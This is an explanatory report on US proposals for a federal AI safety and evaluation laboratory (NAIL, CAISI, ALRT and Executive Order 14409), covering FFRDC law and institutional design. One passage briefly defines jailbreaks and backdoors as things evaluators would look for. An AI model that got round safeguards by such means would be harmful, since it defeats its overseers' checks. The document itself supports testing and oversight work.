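# Proposals for a US national laboratory for AI safety and evaluation, 2023 to 2026

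## What a national laboratory or federally funded research center is

Since 2023, think tanks, members of Congress and advisers to the US president have proposed a federal laboratory that would test advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and study how to make it safe. The plans mostly concern frontier models, meaning AI models at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. Evaluations are structured tests of what a model can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards hold. A small Commerce Department office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), already does some of this work, and the plans differ over what the government should add to it. One would create a new research center under Commerce and hire a contractor to run it. Others would rely on existing research centers or on the Energy Department's laboratories. Still others would build a large government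 facility for frontier models, or enlarge CAISI and leave part of the checking to private auditors.

The term "national laboratory" strictly means one of the Energy Department's laboratories, such as Argonne or Los Alamos, but some of the proposals use it for any large federal research center. The National AI Laboratory (NAIL), for example, would belong to the Commerce Department. It would still have the same legal form as nearly all of the Energy Department's laboratories, a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC).

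### Who owns, runs and pays for an FFRDC

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for federal purchasing, sets the rules for FFRDCs in section *35.017 Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*. Under that section, an FFRDC meets a special, long-term research need that its sponsor, the agency that funds and oversees it, cannot meet as effectively with its own staff or ordinary contractors. A university or group of universities, a nonprofit or an industrial company operates the center, either as a free-standing organization or as a clearly separate unit of a larger one. Several agencies can share a center if one agrees to act as primary sponsor.

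The federal government funds nearly all research and development at FFRDCs. It supplied $31.3 billion of the $31.8 billion that the country's 41 centers spent on R&D in fiscal 2025, according to *R&D Spending at Federally Funded R&D Centers Holds Steady in FY 2025*, published by NCSES, the government's science statistics office.

Ownership is less uniform. NCSES calls the centers government-owned and contractor-operated, and so did the Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2021), a briefing for Congress. The 2026 update, under the same title, opens by describing the centers only as "dependent on federal support." The regulation leaves ownership to each center's founding agreement. Under *35.017-1 Sponsoring agreements*, the two sides must arrange the center's capital so that they can readily tell who owns what if the relationship ends.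 Much of an AI center's value might lie in computing clusters, so ownership would depend partly on whether the center bought or rented them.

An FFRDC's staff work for its operator and are not civil servants, which is a large part of its appeal to people who want the government to employ AI researchers. The Federation of American Scientists memo *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, which proposes NAIL, argues that federal hiring rules and pay limits hold CAISI back, while an FFRDC can recruit from the same pools as industry.

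An FFRDC also has broader access than an ordinary contractor to government and supplier data, including sensitive and proprietary data, and can make more use of federal employees, equipment and property. This could help with AI testing. The Federation of American Scientists expects that some NAIL staff would need security clearances, for instance to check whether a model could leak specific secure information. But the FFRDC provisions do not require a private company to hand over an unreleased model, so a center would still need the developer's consent or a separate law.

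In exchange, the center must work in the public interest with objectivity and independence, stay free of organizational conflicts of interest, and disclose its affairs fully to its sponsor. It may not use its privileged access to compete with private firms. It can take work from other agencies if its agreement allows this and the work is not available from the private sector. An AI center under Commerce could therefore run evaluations for an agency such as the Department of Homeland Security, though the second condition would become harder to meet as more private organizations sold similar tests.

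The sponsor is supposed to choose the goals and let the center choose the methods. A Federation of American Scientists memo cites a panel of experts who held that the best sponsors set "the what" and let the laboratories settle "the how." The memo's example is NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, an FFRDC that the California Institute of Technology manages. In 2011 the National Academies recommended a mission to bring back samples from Mars. NASA decided to launch a new rover, Perseverance, and had the laboratory build and operate it.

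### Three existing forms

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department, is a government-run laboratory. The federal government owns it, and civil servants manage it and do much of its research. The department can redirect their work without renegotiating a contract, and it must hire and pay them under federal rules.

The Biden administration created CAISI within NIST in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and leading AI companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with it. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI in June 2025 and kept it within NIST. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, reports that the department described CAISI as industry's main point of contact in government for testing and joint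 research. By November 2026 it had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and no permanent leader, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. The proposals use the name CAISI.

The *Master Government List of Federally Funded R&D Centers* (2016) lists the Energy Department as the sponsor of Argonne National Laboratory and a company, UChicago Argonne, LLC, as its administrator. At laboratories of this kind, the contract to run the site also serves as the sponsoring agreement, under a standard clause that CustomsMobile reproduces in *970.5235-1 Federally funded research and development center sponsoring agreement*. A contractor running a laboratory may still have limited freedom. The Federation of American Scientists notes that when the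 Energy Department changed its oversight after concerns about how it was managing its centers, the change brought complaints of lost flexibility and micromanagement.

The Software Engineering Institute has a narrower field. Carnegie Mellon University, a private nonprofit, runs it for the Defense Department with a staff of roughly 700. It has deep expertise in building AI systems, but its mission is applied research that brings new capabilities to the military. The Commerce Department has one FFRDC, the National Cybersecurity FFRDC, which the nonprofit MITRE Corporation operates for NIST. Argonne, the Software Engineering Institute and the cybersecurity center have the same legal status but differ in sponsor, size and mission. Mission matters most for AI proposals because a sponsor may give an FFRDC only work that fits the center's stated purpose or special competence.

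### The legal tests for creating one

An agency that wants a new FFRDC must satisfy ten conditions in *35.017-2 Establishing or changing an FFRDC*, which lawyers cite as 48 CFR 35.017-2. Four of them matter most to the dispute over an AI laboratory:

- Existing sources cannot effectively meet the special research need.
- The government has enough expertise of its own to judge the center's work adequately and objectively.
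- The sponsor keeps its support reasonably continuous.
- The center is autonomous, or a separate unit of its parent organization, and it works in the public interest, free of organizational conflicts of interest and open with its sponsor about its affairs.

The condition about existing sources is central to the disagreement, because anyone who thinks current centers could evaluate frontier models has, in effect, a legal objection to founding another. The Federation of American Scientists responds that the Software Engineering Institute concentrates on defense, the National Cybersecurity FFRDC on security, and Los Alamos and Lawrence Berkeley mainly on using AI for scientific discovery. It adds that companies' own laboratories do not give the government expertise that serves the public. This is good evidence that no center has the job now, but weaker evidence that none could take it on, which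 is the standard the regulation sets.

The same ten conditions also apply when a sponsor changes an existing FFRDC's basic purpose and mission. If AI evaluation already falls within a center's mission, the sponsor can simply assign the work. Otherwise, the sponsor faces much the same process as for a new center, although it would start with staff, buildings and an operator in place.

The condition on government expertise means that a contractor-run center cannot fully replace an in-house office, because federal employees must be able to tell good evaluation research from bad. The Federation of American Scientists gives that role to CAISI, so NAIL's legal case depends partly on CAISI's capacity. A department that let CAISI decline would find it harder to show that it could supervise a much larger center.

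Conflicts of interest would make it difficult to choose an operator. Many people who know how to test frontier models have worked for the companies that build them, or take money from those companies. The Federation of American Scientists doesn't name an operator, but suggests that many universities and nonprofits have relevant expertise, including some nonprofits devoted to AI measurement.

The remaining six conditions are more procedural. The sponsor must publish notices, inform the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, set cost controls and get the agency head's approval. It must define the mission clearly enough to separate the center's work from work that other organizations should do. The center may not manufacture in quantity unless legislation allows it.

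### The steps, and where the money comes in

A Federation of American Scientists memo describes the traditional procedure for setting up a center. The agency publishes at least three notices over 90 days, on the government's contracting website and in the Federal Register, describing the planned center and inviting comment. The Office of Federal Procurement Policy, part of the White House budget office, reviews the plan. The sponsor and operator then sign a sponsoring agreement. The memo is this report's only source for the procurement office's review, since the ten conditions mention the science office but not the procurement office.

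The notice requirement has since become lighter. In 2025 the Trump administration began rewriting the whole FAR, and agencies adopted the new text through "class deviations," which are standing permissions to depart from the published regulation. The rewritten Part 35, in *FAR Overhaul*, requires only one notice, at least 90 days before the contract action, and none if a law requires the center. The Department of Energy (2025) adopted the new Part 35 in August of that year. Commerce followed on December 19, when the Department of Commerce's *Class Deviation from the Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2025) adopted Parts 1 through 53. A Commerce laboratory would therefore need one notice instead of three, but the wait would still be about 90 days.

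This version is still provisional. According to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026), the government proposed a permanent rule covering Part 35 on September 18, 2026, with comments due by October 19 and no stated date for a final version.

Under the Commerce Department's rule, *1335.017-2 Establishing or changing an FFRDC*, an internal manual identifies the official who may approve a new center. The sponsoring agreement must state the center's purpose, provide for an orderly closure, include a plan for any retained earnings and specify whether the center may work for others. The agreement can last at most five years. Before each renewal, the sponsor must review whether it still needs the center, whether other sources could now do the work, and whether the center has remained objective and able to respond quickly. Critics have questioned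 how seriously agencies take these reviews. The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges past concerns about transparency, how well agencies weigh the alternatives, and centers taking on work outside their missions.

Choosing an operator takes longer than publishing the notices. NIST published its first notice for the National Cybersecurity FFRDC on April 22, 2013, and awarded the contract to MITRE about 17 months later, on September 24, 2014. The Federation of American Scientists says it usually takes 12 to 18 months to get from notice to full operation, which is long in a field where the leading models change several times a year.

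An agency can identify the need, publish its notice, get its head's approval and sign the agreement without an act of Congress. Congress can also grant the authority by law, as it did in the Homeland Security Act of 2002, which allowed the new Department of Homeland Security to set up one or more FFRDCs. The department created its first in 2004. Before an agency spends Defense Department money on operating an FFRDC that did not exist before June 1986, it must send Congress a report and wait 60 days. That restriction would not apply to a Commerce Department laboratory funded from the department's own budget.

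An agency needs money from Congress to keep a center running. An authorization is a law that permits a program and may suggest a funding level, while an appropriation provides the money. Commerce could found an AI center without a new authorization and might start small with existing funds. But it would probably need appropriations every year to meet the condition of continuous support, and the Federation of American Scientists concedes that NAIL might depend on Congress's appropriations committees.

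### The proposals in brief

Three of the proposals differ widely in legal form. The AI Lead Rapid Response Team (ALRT) would bring several agencies together, and CAISI+ would be a much larger CAISI inside the Commerce Department. Both are substitutes for a new laboratory. NAIL would be a new laboratory, although the memo proposing it also recommends a larger CAISI to oversee it. Plans that rely on the Energy Department's laboratories or other existing centers are also substitutes, while a government facility for training and studying frontier models would be a new institution, whether or not it was an FFRDC.

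| Proposal | Date | Proposer | Host agency | Legal form | New laboratory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALRT | October 2023 | A presidential advisory committee | Several agencies | Multi-agency body | No |
| CAISI+ | June 2025 or later | Policy researchers | Commerce | Enlarged government office | No |
| NAIL | July 2025 or later | Federation of American Scientists | Commerce | New FFRDC | Yes |

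## The case for a new AI laboratory sponsored by the Commerce Department

Commerce sponsors one federally funded research and development center (FFRDC), through NIST. The Energy Department sponsors 16 and the Defense Department 10, according to the Congressional Research Service. NAIL would be Commerce's second FFRDC, and it appears to be the only published plan for a new FFRDC devoted to AI.

The Federation of American Scientists, a nonprofit policy group in Washington, published the memo that proposes NAIL. The memo must be later than July 23, 2025, because it cites the AI Action Plan, which the Trump administration issued that day. It probably dates from before December 19, 2025, when Commerce cut the required public notices from three to one, because it still calls for three. This is weak evidence, since the published regulation kept the old wording. The federation also published *A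 National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, which proposes CAISI+, so it does not necessarily prefer NAIL.

### Why Commerce

The AI Action Plan is a long list of federal policy recommendations. Its subjects range from deregulation and semiconductor manufacturing to model evaluations and biosecurity, according to *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in AGORA, an online collection of AI policy documents. By the Federation of American Scientists' count, nearly two fifths of the recommendations involve the Commerce Department. The department is supposed to create evaluation methods, develop international standards, identify security risks, recruit leading researchers and promote AI exports. It is also supposed to promote research on interpretability (how a model reaches its output), robustness (whether it holds up under unusual or hostile inputs) and control (how to keep it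 within set limits).

The memo argues that nobody in the United States can yet fully describe how advanced models behave or what risks they carry. As a result, it says, companies hesitate to adopt them because they can't be sure that a medical assistant will avoid harmful advice or that an AI agent won't misspend a customer's money. Without trusted tests, the government can't credibly lead the writing of international standards, and it will struggle to find security flaws or decide which technologies to keep from rivals. Commerce would need many more specialists to fix this, but federal hiring and pay rules make them hard to recruit.

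The two-fifths figure is weaker support than it looks. It counts how often Commerce has a part in a recommendation, which is a poor measure of how much technical work each one needs. Export promotion, for instance, is largely trade policy. Two other sources give better evidence of a shortage. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2025) reported in October that staff cuts during the government shutdown were threatening Commerce's AI work, according to people close to the department. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, estimated that CAISI would need at least $84 million a year to carry out all its Action Plan tasks related to AI readiness.

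Not everyone who agrees there is a shortage wants a new laboratory. IFP instead proposes a nonprofit foundation to support NIST and more money for CAISI. Mahmood (2026), in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, blames pay caps, slow hiring and rules that make officials sell their investments, and asks Congress for a special authority to hire AI experts into government. The case for NAIL therefore also has to show that civil service reforms would be too small or too slow for the work.

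### What the staff would do

NAIL's four missions are the science of AI measurement, international standards, security risks and export controls. The Federation of American Scientists presents all four as services to American trade and security. The CAISI+ memo starts instead from concern about global catastrophic risks. Much of the daily work would overlap, but a laboratory designed for Commerce's trade agenda might choose different problems from one designed to prevent disasters.

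NAIL's other work would depend on measurement. Staff would develop standard federal methods for testing and comparing models. Test results are useful to a buyer only if they indicate how a model will perform on real tasks, and predicting that is the difficult part. NAIL would not need to train a frontier model for this work. Researchers could do most of it by experimenting on models that companies have already trained. They might also build small models from scratch, which costs far less than training one at industry scale.

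Under the standards mission, staff would turn those methods into common rules for evaluating models. They would work with companies, for example to reach an industry consensus on how to check a new model for security problems. They would then support American negotiators in international standards bodies. The memo's commercial rationale is that foreign customers will trust American products more if they trust the tests behind them, and that rival countries are promoting their own approaches.

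The security staff would examine foreign and domestic models. They would look for jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, and backdoors, hidden behaviors that a particular input sets off. They would also test whether a model leaks sensitive data and whether an attacker could corrupt it by tampering with its training data. The memo specifically mentions attacks that draw out information about biological weapons. The staff would also research interpretability, robustness and control to make models more secure.

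To inform export controls, staff would determine whether particular AI models or hardware provide capabilities that might justify restrictions. Their findings could also help officials enforce existing controls and negotiate with other governments. This work depends heavily on the measurement work, since an official deciding whether to restrict a chip, for example, would want to know what a buyer could do with models trained or run on it.

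The laboratory would do fundamental research, which could take years but, according to the memo, is necessary for attracting good scientists. Staff would also regularly evaluate new models as they came out, including foreign ones that raised security concerns, and keep some capacity free for emergencies. The laboratory would help federal agencies with their rules for buying AI and give Commerce assessments of how the United States compares with its competitors.

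NAIL would have a broad mission for a single center. The Congressional Research Service describes three official categories of FFRDC: research and development laboratories, study and analysis centers, and systems engineering centers. NAIL would mostly be a research laboratory, but its advice on export controls and international competition resembles the work of a study and analysis center. Its purposes could also conflict. If its security team found a serious flaw in an American model, the laboratory would be publishing damaging information about a product it was partly meant to help sell abroad. The memo implies that honest testing builds trust and so helps exports. That may well be true over many years, but it might not persuade an official in the middle of a trade negotiation.

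### Who would direct the work

Commerce and NIST would choose a contractor, probably a university or nonprofit, to run NAIL under CAISI's oversight. The Federation of American Scientists wants CAISI and the laboratory to share information often and exchange staff occasionally, so that federal officials understand the research and the researchers understand what officials need.

Federal bodies would request projects, and the appropriate offices in Commerce would approve them. Contracts from Commerce and NIST would determine the laboratory's priorities. Researchers could also propose topics, much as the Jet Propulsion Laboratory can propose missions to NASA as well as compete for those NASA plans.

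The memo promises researchers the freedom to pursue hard scientific questions and publish the results, which is much of what NAIL could offer someone who might earn more in industry. Yet contracts would set the priorities, and the memo doesn't reserve any of the budget for research that the staff choose themselves. Officials who needed quick answers about the latest model could easily use up the whole budget. Some security and export-control findings would also be too sensitive to publish. Commerce would have to settle both matters in the sponsoring agreement, or the laboratory might lose its main attraction for scientists.

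Requiring a Commerce office to approve every request could also delay urgent work, such as testing a newly released foreign model. A standing contract for rapid evaluations would probably solve this, although the memo does not propose one.

Besides NAIL, the memo recommends expanding CAISI, which would coordinate standards and technical policy, and supports creating a NIST Foundation. Congress would authorize the foundation as a nonprofit modeled on the CDC Foundation, which raises private money for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The NIST Foundation would collect donations, bring outside partners together and run fellowships. According to the memo, a foundation could not supply steady technical work on a large scale, and an expanded CAISI would still be subject to federal hiring rules. NAIL would supply the research and engineering staff that both lacked.

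### A prototype and a full laboratory

The Federation of American Scientists proposes two possible sizes for a Commerce laboratory. The smaller, the Testbed for AI Competitiveness and Knowledge (TACK), would be a prototype with dozens of researchers and support staff, comparable in cost to the National Cybersecurity FFRDC. It would take on some important tasks and show sooner whether the idea worked. Full NAIL would cover all four missions and could take the lead in shaping international standards. The memo compares it to the Software Engineering Institute.

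Besides scientists, the budget for either version would have to cover developers who collect data and run evaluations, specialists who maintain large computing systems, policy staff who deal with companies and other agencies, and the computing itself.

TACK is the more realistic starting point, but it would save less time than one might expect from a prototype. The memo describes it as a smaller version of the FFRDC rather than a trial under an ordinary contract, so Commerce would have to satisfy the same legal conditions, publish the same notice and select an operator before TACK could open. The time saved would come mainly from hiring fewer people and setting up less equipment.

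The memo also does not specify which of the four missions TACK would take on first, and a few dozen people could not do serious work on all of them. Measurement would be the natural choice because the other missions depend on it, but rapid tests of foreign models would probably win more support in Washington. A prototype that concentrated on those tests would provide little evidence of whether a larger laboratory could do good long-term research.

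### The memo's answers to the legal tests

In its memo, the Federation of American Scientists addresses the four legal conditions most in dispute, and it gives its fullest answer on whether existing sources can meet the need. It argues that the Action Plan shows this need, which will grow as models become more capable. According to the Federation, existing FFRDCs do not concentrate on promoting exports through better evaluation, on measurement for international standards or on the security questions behind export controls. It adds that companies and universities do some of the work, but not enough to cover Commerce's responsibilities.

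The memo addresses government expertise in a single sentence that relies on CAISI and assumes it will stay competent and able to give its honest opinion. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Such reporting would not stop them from judging research quality, but the regulation calls for objective judgment as well as adequate knowledge.

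The memo offers little basis for continuous support beyond the hope of regular appropriations, but long commitments are normal for FFRDCs. The Congressional Research Service notes that Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, an Energy Department center, has operated under the same contract since 1964. Commerce could promise that kind of stability more easily to TACK than to a laboratory of several hundred people.

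The memo does not discuss how to handle the other business of a university or nonprofit that operates NAIL. According to the Congressional Research Service, the ban on using an FFRDC's privileged access to compete for federal research contracts does not extend to the parent organization. A nonprofit could run NAIL as a separate unit while another part of the same organization sold AI evaluations. Commerce could forbid this in the contract, but that would drive away some of the most experienced candidates.

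### Whether existing centers fall short

The claim that no existing center does the job could mean that the centers lack the skill, that they have the skill but a different mission, or only that they answer to another sponsor. The memo's examples differ on these points.

| Existing center | Relevant skill | Main purpose of its AI work | Sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software Engineering Institute | Building and testing AI systems | Defense | Defense Department |
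| National Cybersecurity FFRDC | Security | Cybersecurity | NIST, in Commerce |
| Los Alamos and Lawrence Berkeley | Large AI research programs | Scientific discovery | Energy Department |

The Federation of American Scientists' only objection to the Software Engineering Institute is that its AI work serves the military rather than the broad evaluation of frontier models that NIST needs. The Federation does not question the institute's skill.

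A later memo from the same organization, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), puts much more emphasis on what existing centers can do. In it, Mingyan Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) as independent assessors for the government's classified tests of models' cyber abilities. Liu names the Software Engineering Institute, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and centers run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. These centers already have AI and cybersecurity projects, technical staff and secure buildings, and they know the agencies involved.

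This is the closest thing to a rebuttal of the NAIL memo, though Liu does not present it as one. It shows that the government already has some expertise in assessing cyber risks. It does not show that the centers could create tests that predict everyday performance, or that they have enough people to do so while keeping up their defense work. Neither memo gives the number of people at these centers who can evaluate a frontier model, so the question of skill remains partly open.

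Sponsorship is an obstacle to using the defense centers. The Congressional Research Service reports that the Defense Department must approve all work at its centers before it goes into a contract, so Commerce would need that approval for its projects. If a new Chinese model and an urgent military project arrived in the same week, the Defense Department would decide which came first. Giving a defense center responsibility for trade standards would also invite complaints of "mission creep," or expansion beyond a center's original purpose. Some members of Congress already make this complaint about FFRDCs.

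None of this applies to the National Cybersecurity FFRDC, which NIST already sponsors. The memo's only argument against using that center concerns its mission. This is the weakest part of the case, because Commerce could propose to widen the mission beyond security, subject to the same conditions as founding a new center. MITRE, which operates the center, already does AI work for NIST. King & Spalding's *NIST Establishes AI Centers to Advance U.S. Manufacturing Productivity* (2026) describes a $20 million award in December 2025 for two AI centers in partnership with MITRE, one for manufacturing and one for the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. NIST (2026) later announced that it would use them for two of its projects under the Genesis Mission, a national program to speed up science with AI. These centers are meant to apply AI, so they do not fill the gap that the memo describes, but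 they show that NIST can add AI work with an established partner without founding another FFRDC.

The memo is broadly right about the Energy Department's laboratories. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships* likewise describes the administration's investment in them as a way to accelerate science with AI. But the department's experts also help test models for dangerous capabilities. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, they belong to a CAISI-led task force on the national security risks of AI, along with specialists from the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and other bodies. The task force was still expanding as of May 2026.

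Commerce's own work is a harder problem for the memo. An agency's in-house staff count as an existing source under the FFRDC rules, and CAISI was already performing part of NAIL's mission. An overview of its testing from NIST (2026), dated March 2026, lists these activities:

- automated tests of general ability in software engineering, reasoning and mathematics
- assessments of cyber, chemical and biological capabilities
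- "rapid-fire" evaluations of Chinese frontier models, including DeepSeek's
- tests of how well AI agents resist new kinds of attack.

CAISI also agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys for the rest of the government, evaluate AI during procurement. NIST published guidance on the statistics of language-model evaluations, and an international network on AI measurement published a list of key practices and open questions.

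Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, reported in July 2026 that NIST would use data unavailable elsewhere to grade AI models in selected fields. The first fields were quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to Bennet (2026) in *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*. In October, Scale AI partnered with CAISI to release DualChem, a test meant to help agencies judge the chemical risks of AI models, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Private tests like this matter legally because an FFRDC is supposed to do only what other contractors cannot.

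The gap is therefore mainly in mission and scale. Individual offices, companies and laboratories can do many of the tasks, but no single center is responsible for doing them together, with a long-term research staff that Commerce directs. Skilled staff may also be scarce, although the evidence for this is more about the government's own workforce than the existing FFRDCs. Export-control work probably has the fewest substitutes among NAIL's missions, since it is not the stated purpose of any of the new NIST programs.

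Whether this satisfies the law depends on how Commerce defines its need. If it asked only for quick security tests of new models, CAISI and the existing centers would be strong alternatives, but NAIL would have a much better claim if Commerce asked for a permanent laboratory to develop the science of measurement and apply it to trade. This is somewhat circular, because an agency can always describe its needs so that only a new center would meet them. But the regulation refers to the agency's own requirements, so Commerce would be entitled to start from its own responsibilities.

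### What happened to the proposal

There is no sign that Commerce had published a notice for NAIL, or that any member of Congress had introduced a bill to create it, by early December 2026, and no one appears to have published a direct reply to the memo. The lack of response shows little about the plan's merits, but the lack of a notice affects its timetable. The Federation of American Scientists wanted Commerce to establish the laboratory within two years. To meet that deadline, Commerce needed to publish its first notice by about the middle of 2026, if the memo dates from the second half of 2025 and the process takes about 18 months. At the same pace, a notice in December 2026 would lead to a working laboratory in mid-2028.

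Meanwhile, Commerce and NIST set up or reorganized other AI bodies. In May 2026, NIST renamed and revised a consortium that had brought together more than 280 organizations to work on AI measurement (NIST, 2026). The department also has a National AI Center in San Francisco, which has a similar name to NAIL but is not an FFRDC for testing models. The center began as part of an export program and now also connects federal agencies with AI companies, according to *Commerce Department Expands National AI Center’s Role* (Bordoloi, 2026).

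The bills in Congress closest to NAIL's missions would keep the work inside NIST. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would create a center at NIST to evaluate American and foreign frontier models, support voluntary standards and compare American capabilities with those of rival countries. The House Science Committee advanced the bill on June 25, 2026, a week after its introduction, according to AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). S. 3952, introduced in the U.S. Congress in February 2026, also provides for a center for AI standards and innovation, along with testbeds.

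The House bill does not mention an FFRDC. It would let the Commerce secretary study whether to move the center elsewhere in the department or make it a separate agency. It would also require a yearly report on gaps in the center's expertise, with recommendations for using specialists from outside government. Commerce could use that report to recommend a contractor-run laboratory, but the center itself would be a government office.

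## The case for using research centers that already exist

Two proposals would have the government assign AI testing to FFRDCs it already funds instead of creating a new laboratory. They disagree with NAIL's supporters, who say those centers fall short. The broader one is the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee's *Creating Institutional Structures to Support Safer AI Systems*, which recommended an AI Lead Rapid Response Team (ALRT) in October 2023. The narrower one, Mingyan Liu's October 2026 memo for the Federation of American Scientists, would have Defense Department centers check models against a classified cyber test.

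### The AI Lead Rapid Response Team

The advisory committee, whose members come from industry, universities and civil society, advises the president. It wanted the Commerce Department to lead a group of agencies that would jointly sponsor ALRT, with support from others such as the Defense or Energy Department. Existing FFRDCs would do much of the work, drawing on NIST's guidance and the Energy Department's laboratories. The committee did not choose a center but said several had the capability and the mission.

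ALRT would have six activities:

- keep a current list of AI incidents and risks, warn the people affected and help them respond
- help developers find ways to sort AI systems by risk, test them and verify what they can do
- work with companies, standards bodies, universities and civil society on consistent standards and good practice
- help design and assess AI safety training for federal employees
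- identify the research on security, privacy and social effects that should accompany advances in AI
- work with other countries, when directed, on threats and good practice.

The committee's examples of risks include deepfake videos, systems that leak users' information, and AI's effect on the stability of financial markets. The committee wanted ALRT to be able to test models itself, but most of ALRT's activities would have involved collecting reports and coordinating other people, so it would have been closer to an emergency service than to a research laboratory.

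The committee preferred an FFRDC partly because companies might have to share trade secrets when they reported a flaw or submitted a model for testing, and would need an organization they could trust with that information. An FFRDC with several sponsors could also combine open, restricted and classified work. If someone found a flaw in a public chatbot, for instance, the same team could check whether it affected a military system and whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. The committee also wanted to start quickly, using legal authority and money that agencies already had.

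One of the committee's reasons was that the mission is "inherently governmental." Federal contracting rules, however, reserve inherently governmental functions for federal employees, and FFRDC staff work for a contractor. They could run tests and give advice, but agency officials would have to make any binding decisions.

The committee's precedent was the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT). In the 1980s the Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, set up CERT inside the new Software Engineering Institute. CERT had a baseline capability within several months. The Department of Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency, CISA, now supports CERT's work, while the Defense Department still sponsors the institute.

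CERT is good evidence that an existing center can start quickly and that one agency can support work at another agency's center. It is weaker evidence that Commerce could lead such an arrangement, because the Defense Department controls the priorities of its own centers. The technical work would also differ. CERT dealt with flaws in software already in use, whereas testing an unreleased model requires the developer's consent and a lot of computing power.

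### What the government did instead

Within weeks of the recommendation, the government gave the testing work to an in-house office by setting up CAISI at NIST. CAISI later obtained some of the access that the committee had hoped an FFRDC would provide. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let NIST examine major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Large technology companies made further agreements under President Trump, as the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* reported.

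These agreements weaken the argument that companies will share their secrets only with an FFRDC. But the early ones did not cover every leading developer, and they did not require NIST to tell the public about its tests.

Existing centers took up some of ALRT's other work without Commerce in charge. On November 28, 2023, the Software Engineering Institute (2023) announced an AI Security Incident Response Team to analyze threats and incidents involving AI and research ways to fix vulnerabilities. The institute's researchers had already seen an urgent need for such a team that summer, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team* (2024), although the timing of the announcement suggests a response to the committee. Federal News Network's *A leading research group takes on the artificial intelligence cyber threat question*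 reported that the team's sponsors were in the Defense and Homeland Security Departments.

The team was still taking on new work in 2026. In July, Carnegie Mellon University described FLARE-AI, a system for reporting flaws in AI products. Some reports go to CERT's coordination center, where its experts and the AI team review them. MITRE had already started a program with more than 15 companies to share information about attacks on AI systems and accidents involving them (MITRE, 2024). MITRE operates several FFRDCs, but it ran this program through a separate center.

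The committee was therefore right that existing organizations could handle AI incidents, and the Software Engineering Institute started doing so within months. There is no comparable evidence that these centers could quickly begin testing unreleased frontier models.

### Executive Order 14409

The idea of using existing centers returned in 2026, after the White House gave intelligence agencies a larger part in testing. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it withheld from public release because it could find and exploit unknown software flaws. By May, spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed about who should evaluate models, according to a Washington Post report cited in Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026).

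President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2. It gave the Departments of the Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking a model's cyber abilities. Defense would act through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), its electronic intelligence agency, and Homeland Security through the director of CISA. The departments had to consult NIST, but the order did not give NIST a lead role.

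A model that reaches a certain threshold on these tests becomes a "covered frontier model." The NSA director decides whether a model qualifies after consulting other officials. Under a voluntary framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners." The developer and the government choose those partners together, and the partners' early access is supposed to help protect critical infrastructure. The order says it does not authorize mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

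The order did not settle who would do the technical work. It relies on existing appropriations, and the Congressional Research Service found that it left the resources and proper roles for benchmarking unclear.

The framework is secret. A White House official said it was ready by the August deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). A day later, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details. The government still had not published it on October 13, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) asked which models it covered.

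It was also unclear in August whether the program was fully running. The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted access to "all the models" but did not name any participating companies, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). The White House had told developers that the program would exclude open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify.

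### Defense centers as outside assessors

Liu objects that the NSA helps set the standard and its director then decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. The Treasury and Homeland Security also help set the standard, but the order may give the director more power than Liu describes. It tells the departments to determine "the threshold" and then assigns "such a determination" to the director. The second phrase could mean the decision about a particular model, as Liu assumes, or the choice of the threshold itself.

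If the director wrongly designated a model, its developer would face delays and the government would waste staff time. A developer might also release a dangerous model without the necessary safeguards if the director failed to designate it. Liu also worries that developers will stay away from a voluntary program if they cannot see the tests or check that the government treats every company alike.

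The NSA's own use of AI is another reason for outside checks, although Liu does not raise it. The New York Times reported, according to Defense One, that the agency was already using a version of Mythos to test the defenses of military networks and its ability to find weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Designating a model opens the way to early government access, so the NSA could benefit from designating more models. The order does call for limits on how the government uses that access.

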